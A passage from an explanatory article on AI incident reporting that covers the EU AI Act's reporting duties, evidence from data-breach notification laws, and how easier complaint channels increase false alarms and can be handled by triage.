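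Article 73 of the EU AI Act is broader in some ways. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths and injuries. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, by up to 16 months for hiring tools. Since August 2025, a separate article has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

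These duties are too recent for anyone to know whether they make AI safer, but other fields offer some evidence. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have protected data better because they knew they would have to admit a breach.

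The wording of a reporting law can undo much of its benefit. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. US carmakers exploited unclear rules about safety defects by denying that a problem was a defect or was related to safety. An AI company could as easily argue that its model had not caused an injury.

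Incident reporting requirements mostly improve disclosure, since they apply after something has gone wrong. They can also support foresight when other companies learn about a failure in time to avoid a similar one. But people who expect to be fined for an honest report have a reason not to write one, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible.

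### When more reports mean fewer discoveries

Making problems easier to report also brings in more false alarms. Suppose an airline receives 200 complaints a month, 30 of which describe real failures, and its staff have time to investigate 100, chosen at random. The airline then simplifies its complaint form and receives many more complaints.

| | Complaints | Real failures among them | Complaints investigated | Real failures found |
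|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form | 200 | 30 | 100 | 15 |
| Simpler form | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 6 |

The simpler form doubles the number of correct warnings but reduces the number that staff find by more than half. They would have to investigate 250 complaints a month to do as well as before. Deng and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who had thousands of user reports and no good way to pick out the valuable ones. The maintainers of curl had the same problem until the quality of their reports improved.

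A stricter threshold would shorten the queue, but it could exclude the most useful warnings. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm. Hospitals can learn from these near misses before a patient gets hurt, and a rule that accepted only harmful incidents would discard them.

Sorting the queue of complaints is usually better than closing it. Staff can group complaints about the same answer and investigate each group once, which saves time if most of the increase is duplicates. They can also read a random sample of the complaints they would otherwise ignore, to estimate how many real failures they are missing. Prioritizing people whose earlier reports were correct also saves time, but it puts anyone reporting for the first time at the back of the queue, including users like the one who complained about Sydney.
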